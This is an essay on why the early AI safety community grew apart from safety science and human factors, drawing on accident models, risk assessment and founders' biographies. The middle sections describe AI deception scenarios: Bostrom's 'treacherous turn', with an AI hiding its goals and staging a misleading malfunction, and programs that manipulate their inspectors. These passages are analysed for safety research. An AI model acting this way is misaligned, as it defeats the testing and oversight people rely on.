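# Why the early AI safety community developed apart from safety science and human factors

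## The two fields and the explanations offered for their separation

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in technical and organisational systems and how to prevent them. Its applied side, safety engineering, involves finding hazards in a system, designing them out, testing the result and arguing that it is safe enough to use. Human factors, a neighbouring discipline with roots in psychology, is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and how design causes or prevents their errors. Both fields developed around aviation and nuclear power and spread to medicine and software.

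The AI safety community, the younger of the two, consists of the researchers, funders and writers who organised from about 2000 around the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe. Its members used the word "safety" but took little from the people who had been using it for decades. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked among safety engineers before studying how AI can learn human values, described the resulting split in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Both groups said they worked on AI safety, but one had long experience of assuring the safety of real autonomous systems, while the other studied the consequences of machines smarter than people.

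The split has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians listen to.

### Five ideas from safety science

Safety scientists work with accident models, which are general accounts of how accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) warns that a model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results. The standard early example is Herbert Heinrich's domino model, from the 1930s. It represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, most of which stand for something about the worker or something the worker did. Later safety scientists have devoted much of their work to disputing this model.

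In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in some systems, however good the training and equipment. He explained in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that in a normal accident, everyone tries to be safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and then cascade. He attributed the interaction to complexity and the cascade to tight coupling, which means that a disturbance in one part reaches the others before anybody can step in.

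Perrow's model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed. Perrow explains that the indicator registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators saw one vessel filling up, feared that it would fill completely, and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core then overheated and partly melted. The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the accident to a combination of equipment, design and personnel. A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, while consultants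 to the regulator traced the operators' errors to poor equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training. The consultants' explanation is the human factors view, and the regulator went on to demand better instruments and controls as well as better training.

Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres, disputed Perrow's theory. They held that good organisation can keep even complex and tightly coupled systems safe. Perrow himself used the term "normal accident" narrowly. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because, in his view, the managers there had not tried to run the plants safely.

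The psychologist James Reason (2000) offered a less fatalistic picture in *Human error*, comparing an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely does harm; an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. The holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures left behind, sometimes years earlier.

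A death at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham in 2001 fits this pattern closely. The active failure was that a doctor injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into a young man's spine, where it is lethal. But the doctor had been on the ward for five weeks and had given spinal drugs only once before, and the colleague supervising him had been in his post for three days. Hospital policy was to keep vincristine away from the ward while staff were giving spinal drugs, but that day the vincristine and the spinal drug arrived together. Toft (2001), in *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, attributed the death to a failure of the whole socio-technical system.

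Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected altogether the model of accidents as chains of events. She is the best-known figure in system safety, the school that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out her position that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She defines a hazard as a system state that, together with the worst conditions in its surroundings, will lead to a loss. She therefore argues that engineers should identify the states a system must never enter and ask who or what keeps it out of them. In her account, every controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. Many accidents happen because the controller's model no longer matches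 the process.

Leveson's method for applying this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be unsafe if it were missing, happened in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, lasted too long, or stopped too soon. The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe case.

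In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In STPA terms, the hazard is a car approaching an obstacle without slowing, and the missing control action is braking. Two controllers, the automation and the driver, could have braked. The American crash investigators, whom Dobbe quotes, found that the automation could not identify a crossing truck and that its design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods. The resulting constraint applies to a third controller, the manufacturer, which must either keep drivers engaged or restrict the system to roads where its detection limits do no harm.

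Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the driver's position long before such cars existed. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take control when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated observer cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Manual skill fades without use, so the operator is out of practice when the process starts behaving strangely and they have to take over. And if the computer is there because it decides better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

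Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to attend the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She took this as a sign that skill matters to operators, who want to know that they can cope if they have to take over. Requiring them to keep a log of readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

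Probabilistic risk assessment came out of nuclear engineering. The analyst starts from an initiating event, lists what else must go wrong to cause a serious accident, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its feedwater once in a hundred years, that the relief valve then sticks open one time in fifty, and that the operators miss it one time in ten. The result is one unnoticed leak in 50,000 years of operation. This result depends heavily on the last figure. If the control panel shows the valve as closed, the operators may miss the leak nine times in ten, and the result becomes one in about 5,600 years.

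A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may include a risk calculation. Britain adopted the idea for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to write a safety case for its own installation and submit it to the regulator, rather than only show that it had the prescribed equipment.

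Safety scientists disagree among themselves about much of this. Leveson doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk, and Perrow thought that the unknown interactions in a complex system could not be calculated. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's word "ironies" to their own discipline, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation can enlarge the problems it is meant to solve. An outsider looking for settled findings in safety science in 2000 would have found disagreement, but also plenty to read. Perrow's book on normal accidents had appeared in 1984, Reason's on human error in 1990 and Leveson's first on software safety in 1995. Of the five ideas, only Leveson's control view and STPA had yet to appear.

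### The AI safety community up to 2016

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to build an advanced AI, but within a few years its staff had turned to the dangers of one. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
- **2005:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its researchers studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
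- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far more intelligent than people might escape their control. It carried the subject to a wide public.
- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers.
- **2016:** Machine-learning researchers entered in earnest. A group from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's judgement set the early technical agenda, and Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley.

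Much of the later technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

### What "developed apart" can mean

The claim that the early AI safety community developed apart from safety science covers four kinds of separation, and evidence for one kind only weakly supports another.

Few people may have trained or worked in both fields. Ward is an exception, and he wrote his essay to give researchers in each field some insight into the other. The two fields may also have rarely cited each other. Anyone can check this by counting references, but a writer can absorb an idea without citing its source or cite a book without using it. Concepts are harder to trace because two groups may reach the same idea separately and express it in different words. For instance, both may conclude that a person cannot supervise a machine that makes better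 decisions than he does.

Whether the AI safety community used the methods of safety engineering depends on how broadly those methods are defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on unusual inputs and deliberate attacks can count as reliability engineering, and that work on badly specified rewards can count as hazard identification. On that reading, the AI safety community was doing safety engineering all along, without using its name or its literature. On a stricter reading, only someone who carries out an STPA or writes a safety case is using the older field's methods. The two fields were never completely separate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list Yampolskiy and Fox, writing in 2013, among those who tie AI safety to safety engineering.

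Neglect of safety science may not have been specific to the AI safety community. Dobbe found in 2022 that the lessons of system safety had yet to be absorbed in the general literature on AI systems or in policy proposals. If most computer scientists ignored Perrow and Leveson, the AI safety community's peculiar beliefs help explain the separation only to the extent that it stood further from safety science than other AI researchers did, or stayed away for different reasons.

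### Boundary work

One explanation uses the concept of boundary work, from the sociology of science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for scientists' efforts to distinguish their work from other activities in order to gain authority, money or independence. They do this by attributing selected characteristics to their own field so that it compares well with a rival.

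Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as abstract and pure when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines owed little to university research. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is all of these things. He is interested in how Tyndall's choice of description changed with his opponent.

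He expected boundary work when a group wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep rivals out of its own, or protect its independence by placing blame elsewhere. He thought that disciplines and specialties within science draw lines against one another in the same way. The test for boundary work is fairly demanding. A historian needs to find that the group contrasted itself with a particular rival and had something to gain from doing so. Studying a different subject and saying so is not enough. A description that changes with the audience is further evidence.

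### Six explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' training lay in other fields | Biographies without engineering practice; early writings without accident studies | Founders who knew the accident literature and left it aside |
| The founders believed that nobody could learn from accidents with advanced AI | Early texts that reject trial and error because the first failure would be the last | The same writers relying on past accidents, or a belief that appears only after the split |
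| Members deliberately marked off existential risk from ordinary safety | Strategy discussions that weigh the cost of association with everyday harms | Stable definitions; attempts to recruit safety engineers |
| Members preferred proof to weaker evidence | Agendas that dismiss testing and probability estimates | The same distance from safety science among members who test and measure |
| Money and venues were separate | Grants and meetings with few people in common from an early date | Shared money or meetings that led to no exchange |
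| Safety scientists lacked interest | Safety journals silent on advanced AI; refused invitations | Safety engineers who wrote on the subject and got no answer |

Several of these explanations can be true, and they can apply to different periods. Researchers' training might explain why the fields first separated, and money might explain why they stayed apart.

The explanation that early AI safety researchers lacked training in safety science is the easiest to confirm, but that ease is a reason to distrust it. Almost everyone who starts a new field lacks training in some older, relevant one. A better test of the explanation would be whether members with an engineering background read the accident literature when their colleagues did not.

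The belief that the first serious failure of an advanced AI would end human history, leaving nobody to investigate it, would justify neglecting accident investigation but not hazard analysis, which engineers also do on designs that nobody has built yet. Safety scientists had already faced a version of the problem of having no accidents to learn from. Perrow wrote that past accidents are no guide to highly infrequent events, and nuclear engineers calculated the chance of a meltdown before any large commercial plant had suffered one. If the early community passed over both accident investigation and hazard analysis, the belief cannot be the whole reason.

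When assessing whether the fields separated because they were deliberately distinguished from each other, a document's date matters as much as its wording. A strategy document from 2015 cannot explain why an institute founded in 2000 had no safety engineers, though it may help explain why the fields remained separate.

The fourth explanation, that the demand for proof kept the fields apart, is complicated by formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design or program meets a precise specification. Safety engineers use it too, for example on railway signalling, so an interest in proof could have drawn the community towards that part of safety engineering. The machine-learning researchers who arrived in 2016 provide a rough test, because they ran experiments where MIRI had sought theorems. If the explanation is right, the fields should have grown closer from that year on.

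It is hard to tell whether money and venues caused the separation or resulted from it. Funders may have kept the fields apart, or they may have funded fields that people's ideas had already separated. Evidence that funders refused grants to safety engineers would support the first explanation more strongly than evidence that they gave grants to philosophers.

Lack of interest among safety scientists is the hardest explanation to document, since people seldom write down why they did not take up a subject. Ward's account gives it some initial plausibility. He describes a field that focused on current and near-term technology and had only recently turned to machine learning. Its members set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them. In 2000, no advanced AI existed for anyone to write requirements for.

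## Biographies: what the founders had trained in

Ten people did much to shape the AI safety community before 2016: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares at MIRI; Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute; and Paul Christiano, Roman Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark at universities. Going by their CVs, official biographies and interviews, none had been a safety engineer, worked in a nuclear plant or for an aircraft maker, or studied accidents.

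Yudkowsky never attended college. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he tells people at parties, and one of his answers was "decision theorist", meaning someone who studies how to choose well under uncertainty. Muehlhauser joined the institute in 2011 and soon ran it. He told MIRI in an interview that year that he had studied psychology at university, found that he learned faster alone, and had since read about one field of science or philosophy after another.

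Soares had the most conventional engineering career of the three. MIRI's *Nate Soares* lists jobs at Google, Microsoft and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and contract work for the US Department of Defense. Apparently neither of the last two brought him close to safety engineering, though they might have. According to The Org's *Nate Soares*, a profile on a site that collects staff pages, he wrote software at NIST to make building designs more energy-efficient and did his contract work at the National Defense University.

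The Oxford founders were philosophers with scientific training. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, a master's in philosophy and physics, a thesis in computational neuroscience and a doctorate in philosophy. Sandberg has a background in computer science, neuroscience and medical engineering, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Anders Sandberg*, and wrote his doctoral thesis on neural network models of human memory. Ord began in computer science at Melbourne, then switched to philosophy, which he studied at Oxford from 2003 to 2009.

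Christiano took a mathematics degree at MIT and a computer science doctorate at Berkeley, according to NIST (2024). In MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he says the doctorate was in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from data. Yampolskiy is also a computer scientist. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* describes his 2008 dissertation on detecting intruders on a computer system, partly from their behavior. Tegmark studied economics and physics in Stockholm. He then spent most of 25 years on cosmology and quantum information, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*.

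Russell came closest to working in a hazardous setting. He studied physics and computer science, and the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS* credits him with a monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The Org's *Stuart Russell* says he did research from 2008 on monitoring patients in intensive care. But his subject there was computational physiology, and the treaty system detects bomb tests. Sandberg came to a related subject later. According to the CV in the European Forum Alpbach's *PhD Anders SANDBERG*, he worked from 2013, when his institute was eight years old, on a joint project with the insurer Amlin about the dangers of relying on risk models.

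A CV doesn't show what somebody has read, so Muehlhauser, who read widely and talked about it, is a useful check. After losing his evangelical faith, he studied why human judgement fails. That is a topic in psychology, the discipline that human factors grew out of, and it is close to the subject of Reason's work on human error. Yet when his interviewer asked which fields bore on making an advanced AI benefit people, he named neuroscience, economists' techniques for working out preferences, game theory, the psychology of concepts and several branches of ethics, but not safety engineering.

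Muehlhauser's list followed from how he saw the problem. He thought a much more intelligent machine would eventually find a way round any constraints on its behaviour, so he concluded that it had to want what people want. He therefore needed to learn what people want, which accident investigators could not help him with. Since he was free to read anything, his choice owes more to this belief than to his degree.

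### Software safety began with the same degrees

Training cannot be the whole explanation, because the founders of software safety had trained in similar subjects to the founders of AI safety. Leveson had degrees in mathematics, management and computer science. About a week into her first faculty post, she recalls in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, a system safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft telephoned about a new torpedo with 15 microprocessors. His team had no idea what to do about the software. She told him she knew nothing about torpedoes or safety, and she thought the problem was reliability. He said it was safety, and that his team had found nobody else willing to help.

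She got interested and kept working on it. By 1993 she had consulted for the Department of Defense and was chairing the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). In her own short biography, copied in LittleSis' *Nancy Leveson*, she says she started out as a computer science professor and "somehow morphed herself into an aerospace engineer".

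The man from Hughes, who brought her the problem, belonged to a discipline that aerospace engineers had created in the 1950s for intercontinental missiles. She was new to the field, and he could tell her that her first guess was wrong. The distinction he drew on the telephone between safety and reliability later became central to her teaching.

Thirty years after the call, Leveson told MIT News that most engineering schools offered almost no training in system safety and that engineers had to learn it on the job. The ten lacked this training, as did nearly everyone with a technical education. Even a founder of the AI safety community with an engineering degree would probably have known no more about hazard analysis than Yudkowsky did.

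John Rushby is a closer comparison because he builds tools for formal verification, the speciality MIRI most admired. In *John Rushby*, he describes two computer science degrees from Newcastle and a first job in computer graphics and early animation systems. He joined SRI International, a Californian contract research institute, in 1983. The Online Books Page's *More about John Rushby* lists two of his reports that NASA published, one on flight-control systems in 1991 and one on airborne systems in 1993. According to the IT History Society's *John Rushby*, he also wrote the section on formal methods for an American aviation authority handbook on certifying aircraft, and his group's industrial partners included Honeywell, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell-Collins.

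Rushby, like MIRI's researchers, wanted to prove theorems about machines. His theorems were about flight computers that NASA and aircraft firms meant to use, and the computers' intended users could say what counted as a dangerous failure.

Missy Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, belongs to a later generation but followed the same order. George Mason University's *Mary (Missy) Cummings* lists a mathematics degree in 1988, eleven years as a naval officer and pilot, and then a doctorate in systems engineering.

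In these cases, working for aviation or defence predicts an interest in safety engineering better than a degree does. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people become founders of software safety by having safety clients, so any sample of founders will show that pattern. A fair test would also count the computer scientists who had such clients and did not take up safety engineering. Leveson's story includes some of them, since Hughes had evidently asked others before it approached her, a professor one week into the job.

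Soares is another exception, because he had a defence contract but took nothing of the kind from it. The deciding factor seems to be whether someone's work involves a particular hazard and colleagues who already know how to analyse one. None of these people is an example from nuclear power, but the field loosely fits the pattern, since Perrow, a sociologist, built his theory around an accident at a nuclear plant.

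The AI safety community could not easily have had such a client in 2000, because nobody was operating an advanced AI. The lack of clients is hard to separate from the belief that accidents with advanced AI would teach nothing, since both come from the technology not existing yet. But the two explanations predict different things for later years. If the obstacle was a lack of clients, contact with safety engineers should have grown once companies had AI systems to sell. The products should have made little difference if the obstacle was the belief.

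### The risk analysts

A few early members came from risk analysis, a profession close to safety science and human factors. Risk analysts estimate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it. Their methods include probabilistic risk assessment, but they can spend a whole career without studying the control panels that operators use.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at the Society for Risk Analysis's annual meeting in 2010 and founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) the next year. Barrett had trained in Carnegie Mellon's doctoral programme in engineering and public policy, and had worked on energy, the environment and terrorism. He told Baum, in an interview for the institute's website, that he used probabilistic methods to study how a nuclear war might start inadvertently. He was then on a nuclear security fellowship at the think tank RAND. Baum had neither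 comparable training in risk analysis nor a comparable employer. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists optics, applied mathematics, electrical engineering and a geography doctorate on climate economics. He seems to have reached risk analysis through its professional society rather than through a degree or a client.

Jason Matheny had published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the society's journal, *Risk Analysis*, in 2007. Bostrom and Sandberg published an article there in 2010 on why the historical record may understate disasters that would have left nobody to keep records. Publishing in the journal did not make any of them a risk analyst, but the articles are evidence that risk analysts, at least, were willing to consider work on human extinction. The society's 2010 meeting also included two sessions on global catastrophic risk, with Baum as co-chair.

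Their approach stayed at the edge partly because of money. Baum (2015), in *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*, told readers of a web forum that he was the institute's only full-time employee. He wanted to compare all the great risks in one study, but most institutional funders had programmes on only one risk at a time. MIRI, by contrast, had eight full-time staff as early as 2011, at a cost of $368,000 a year. Baum was seeking donations when he wrote, which is a reason not to rely on his account of the finances alone.

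He also blamed himself. He thought the institute's biggest mistake was its unfocused mix of projects. It was most involved in work on nuclear weapons, through which he was getting to know diplomats at the United Nations, and AI was one of several risks it studied. It published mainly in academic journals, while much of the AI safety community was reading blogs.

The method could produce very uncertain estimates. When Baum, Barrett and a colleague estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, their answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. In *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Baum attributes this range to quantities that nobody knows well, such as how likely people are to respond to a false alarm. The reactor calculation had the same weakness, because its result depended heavily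 on how often the operators would miss a leak. Both are human factors questions. Since the range was this wide for a weapon that armies had kept for decades, an estimate for a machine nobody had built was unlikely to persuade a sceptic. Baum and Barrett did later draw up a fault tree for advanced AI, which is a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident.

Baum was in regular contact with the Future of Humanity Institute, and nothing in his account suggests that the rest of the community shut him out. They informally divided the work, with the Oxford institute developing fundamental theory and Baum's own institute making ideas more applied. The theorists therefore had no need to learn risk analysis themselves.

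In the same GiveWell conversation, Baum did suggest a possible client. He proposed persuading DARPA, the American defence research agency, to build safety considerations into its robotics programmes. He reasoned that the Department of Defense might be interested in preventing bad accidents because it already ran programmes that could cause them, but he added that it might find the risk from AI too speculative.

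### Recruitment through Less Wrong

The community's way of recruiting helped preserve its founders' interests, as Muehlhauser's path shows. Yudkowsky had written hundreds of blog articles on rationality because he wanted a community of people who could think clearly about problems like advanced AI. Those articles became the first content of Less Wrong, a group blog on how to form true beliefs and make better decisions. Muehlhauser found the site through his interest in rationality, began writing for it, and quickly collected more than 10,000 points from readers' votes, which brought him to the institute's attention. A former visiting fellow suggested that he apply for the same programme. He then spent months as a volunteer, writing articles, drafting the strategic plan and teaching at a camp in Berkeley, where over twenty people took classes on probability, effective philanthropy and existential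 risk. He told MIRI that the institute hired only people who had first done a good deal of volunteer work.

Each step selected people who already liked what the founders liked. They had to enjoy the articles, write things that other readers would vote for, and be able to afford months of unpaid work. A mid-career safety engineer at Honeywell could have done all this, but had little reason to come across the site. The people who passed through then taught the next group. Money also came through Less Wrong, which Muehlhauser called an indispensable source of both people and funds. No donor to the 2011 summer appeal gave more than $25,000, so no single donor could have set the institute a practical problem as a customer might.

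The institute also turned people away by discipline. Programmers sometimes offered to help, and Muehlhauser reported that the reply was "What we need are mathematicians." He thought that most of the open problems lay in mathematics and philosophy, and was not rejecting safety engineers in particular.

This mechanism better explains how a gap could last than how it opened, and it is uncertain how widely it applied. It describes one institute around 2011, whereas Christiano and Russell came up through university departments and Bostrom's institute hired academics. Surveys of researchers' training cannot settle the question for the early years if they reach only people who joined once the field was large and stayed in it. Such surveys miss anyone who looked at Less Wrong in 2009, found nothing about accidents and did not join the field.

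GCRI would have chosen people with different training, but in 2015 Baum had no money to hire them. When asked that year which researchers he needed most, he named people who could do detailed risk analysis like that in the nuclear war paper, and people who could devise measures that politicians and engineers would be willing to carry out.

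## Founding arguments: why learning from accidents seemed impossible

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* is an early written source for the belief that accidents with advanced AI would teach nothing. It sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and defined existential risks as both global and terminal. Bostrom thought that people had learned to cope with ordinary dangers through trial and error, and his examples were dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics, and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. For existential disasters, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would need the foresight to anticipate new threats and the will to pay for prevention. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he added that humanity's long survival is little comfort, because it has no record of surviving the threats it is now creating.

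Yudkowsky (2006) applied similar reasoning to AI in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He noted that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from statistics, and that physicists can use a well-confirmed theory to rule out some imagined disasters in particle accelerators. He thought AI was more worrying because it had neither statistics nor a confirmed theory. He also argued that people could not predict how an AI would behave by imagining a person in its place, since two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia. He wanted developers to work like civil engineers, who design one bridge that they can show will carry 30 tons and need not predict what every possible structure will do.

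Yudkowsky also distrusted tests, and told a story about the US Army that he admitted might be apocryphal. In the story, researchers trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it correctly classified every photograph they had held back for testing. It then failed at the Pentagon. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky feared that an AI trained to make people smile might please its programmers while it was weak, then cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces once it was able to. The AI would not have deceived anyone, because it would be acting as it always had, but in circumstances that its tests never covered.

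Bostrom's argument in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, centers on deception. He imagines a future in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter machines, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. When researchers test a far more general AI in a closed environment, it behaves very well, and they release it. The AI then makes what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". It has goals its makers did not intend, and it cooperates only while it is weak, then strikes once it is strong. It might even arrange a reassuring malfunction, so that the engineers who examine the failure learn a false lesson and put more trust in its successor.

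Taken together, these texts make an argument in four steps, which Muehlhauser once shortened to the remark that one cannot repeatedly test such a system and switch it off:

1. The first serious failure of an advanced AI may leave nobody able to use its lessons.
2. Until somebody builds such a system, there is nothing to test and there are no failures to record.
3. Once somebody has built one, good behaviour does not prove it safe, because it may be hiding its goals or may act differently when it has more power.
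4. Its developers therefore have to establish that it is safe before they switch it on.

### How aviation learns from accidents

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that the crew had taken their approach clearance as permission to descend, while the controllers expected pilots to keep clear of high ground themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

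One crash led to an investigation and prompted the regulator to change the rules for approach clearances and require airliners to carry an alarm that warns of approaching ground. It also led NASA to begin running a confidential system in 1976 through which pilots and controllers could report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Reports of near misses are the most valuable part of this process, because a near miss can have the same causes as an accident and leaves everyone alive to describe them.

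Learning from accidents often fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that before many famous disasters, somebody knew of the hazard and the organisation did not act. Before failed rubber seals in its boosters destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, some engineers knew the seals could fail. Hospitals and regulators discounted the early injuries from the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The paper also repeats the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". The saying supports Bostrom more than the paper acknowledges, since it implies that even the most careful industries have often needed a disaster before they changed their habits.

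A record of minor incidents can also be misleading when no machine is deceiving anyone. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The company had taken its improving record on personal injuries, such as slips and falls, as a sign that the refinery was safe. But the precautions that prevent falls do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. The public in Bostrom's scenario makes the same mistake when it infers from fewer truck crashes that a general AI will be safe. Safety scientists had written about this mistake, and their work would have strengthened his argument.

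### Which premise does the damage

People could not investigate an existential disaster afterwards, but they could still learn from near misses that came before it. Bostrom did so in 2002, in the same paper that ruled out trial and error. He described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal. He took this as a warning about what somebody might do to smallpox.

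Bostrom also discussed microscopic robots that might reproduce out of control and consume the living world. Although nobody had built one, he listed ways to prevent the accident: doing without self-replication, making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keeping them in sealed environments, or designing them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Safety engineers would recognise this as designing out the hazard. Such accidents worried him less than deliberate misuse, though he warned that an arms race might prevent people from taking the precautions.

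His paragraph on badly programmed superintelligence has no such list. It describes a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. He probably left out the list because he believed, as Muehlhauser did, that a superintelligence would find a way around any constraint, which a microscopic robot would not try to do.

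The possibility of deception damages incident learning most, because it affects near misses as well. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe in a way that tests will reveal, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe but well behaved whenever anyone tests it. If it passes every test, the second possibility is ruled out, and the chance that it is safe rises to 50 out of 60, or about 83 per cent. More tests of the same sort will not raise it further. In general, if *s* is the prior chance that the AI is safe and *m* the prior chance that it is unsafe but mimics safety, such tests cannot raise the chance that it is safe above *s*/(*s* + *m*).

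*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, compares testing a weak AI to learn about a strong one with drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. The samples give a statistical guarantee only about the first barrel, and they are evidence about the second only to the extent that the two are alike.

An AI might pass a test by pretending to be safe, but a failure is still strong evidence of a problem, unless the AI staged it as Bostrom imagined. Anyone who took deception seriously therefore had a reason to collect incidents carefully, even while distrusting a clean record.

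Engineers had encountered a milder problem, in which a system's behaviour changes with circumstances. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In 2014, MIRI had described a different hazard, a program that predicts how its inspectors will react and chooses actions that make it look safer than it is. The software in the aircraft did nothing of this kind. MIRI argued that an analyst who used only the categories of ordinary software failure would overlook such a hazard.

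Kroll and colleagues criticise Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others, for treating AI as an alien technology that needs a new science of safety. They reply that AI systems, like reactors, consist of people, organisations and incentives as well as machinery, and that safety depends on how these interact. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing from existing safety science carries over to AI, but it doesn't address the possibility of deception by AI, because they decline to discuss hypothetical future systems.

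Their objection is stronger against Bostrom's story. Before his AI escapes, its developers have invested too much to stop, powerful industries want the technology, and scientists have built careers on it. False alarms have discredited anyone who still objects. These are the kind of organisational causes that Perrow and other sociologists had studied for decades. Bostrom treats them as the setting for the AI's deception, but a regulator or a company could change each of them.

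### Estimating accidents that had never happened

Yudkowsky named two ways to judge a rare disaster: statistics of past cases and a confirmed physical theory. Nuclear engineers had been using a third since the 1970s. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated how often the core of a large commercial reactor would melt, which had not yet happened. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, used two actual plants as models and carried out a probabilistic risk assessment of each, starting from events such as a burst pipe or a loss of electrical power.

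The team then broke each safety system down into pumps, valves, switches and human actions. Plants had operated for too short a time to have any record of meltdowns, but pumps and valves had failed often enough in nuclear stations and other industries for the team to estimate their failure rates. Psychologists supplied estimates of how often operators would make particular mistakes. The team combined these figures and estimated roughly one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

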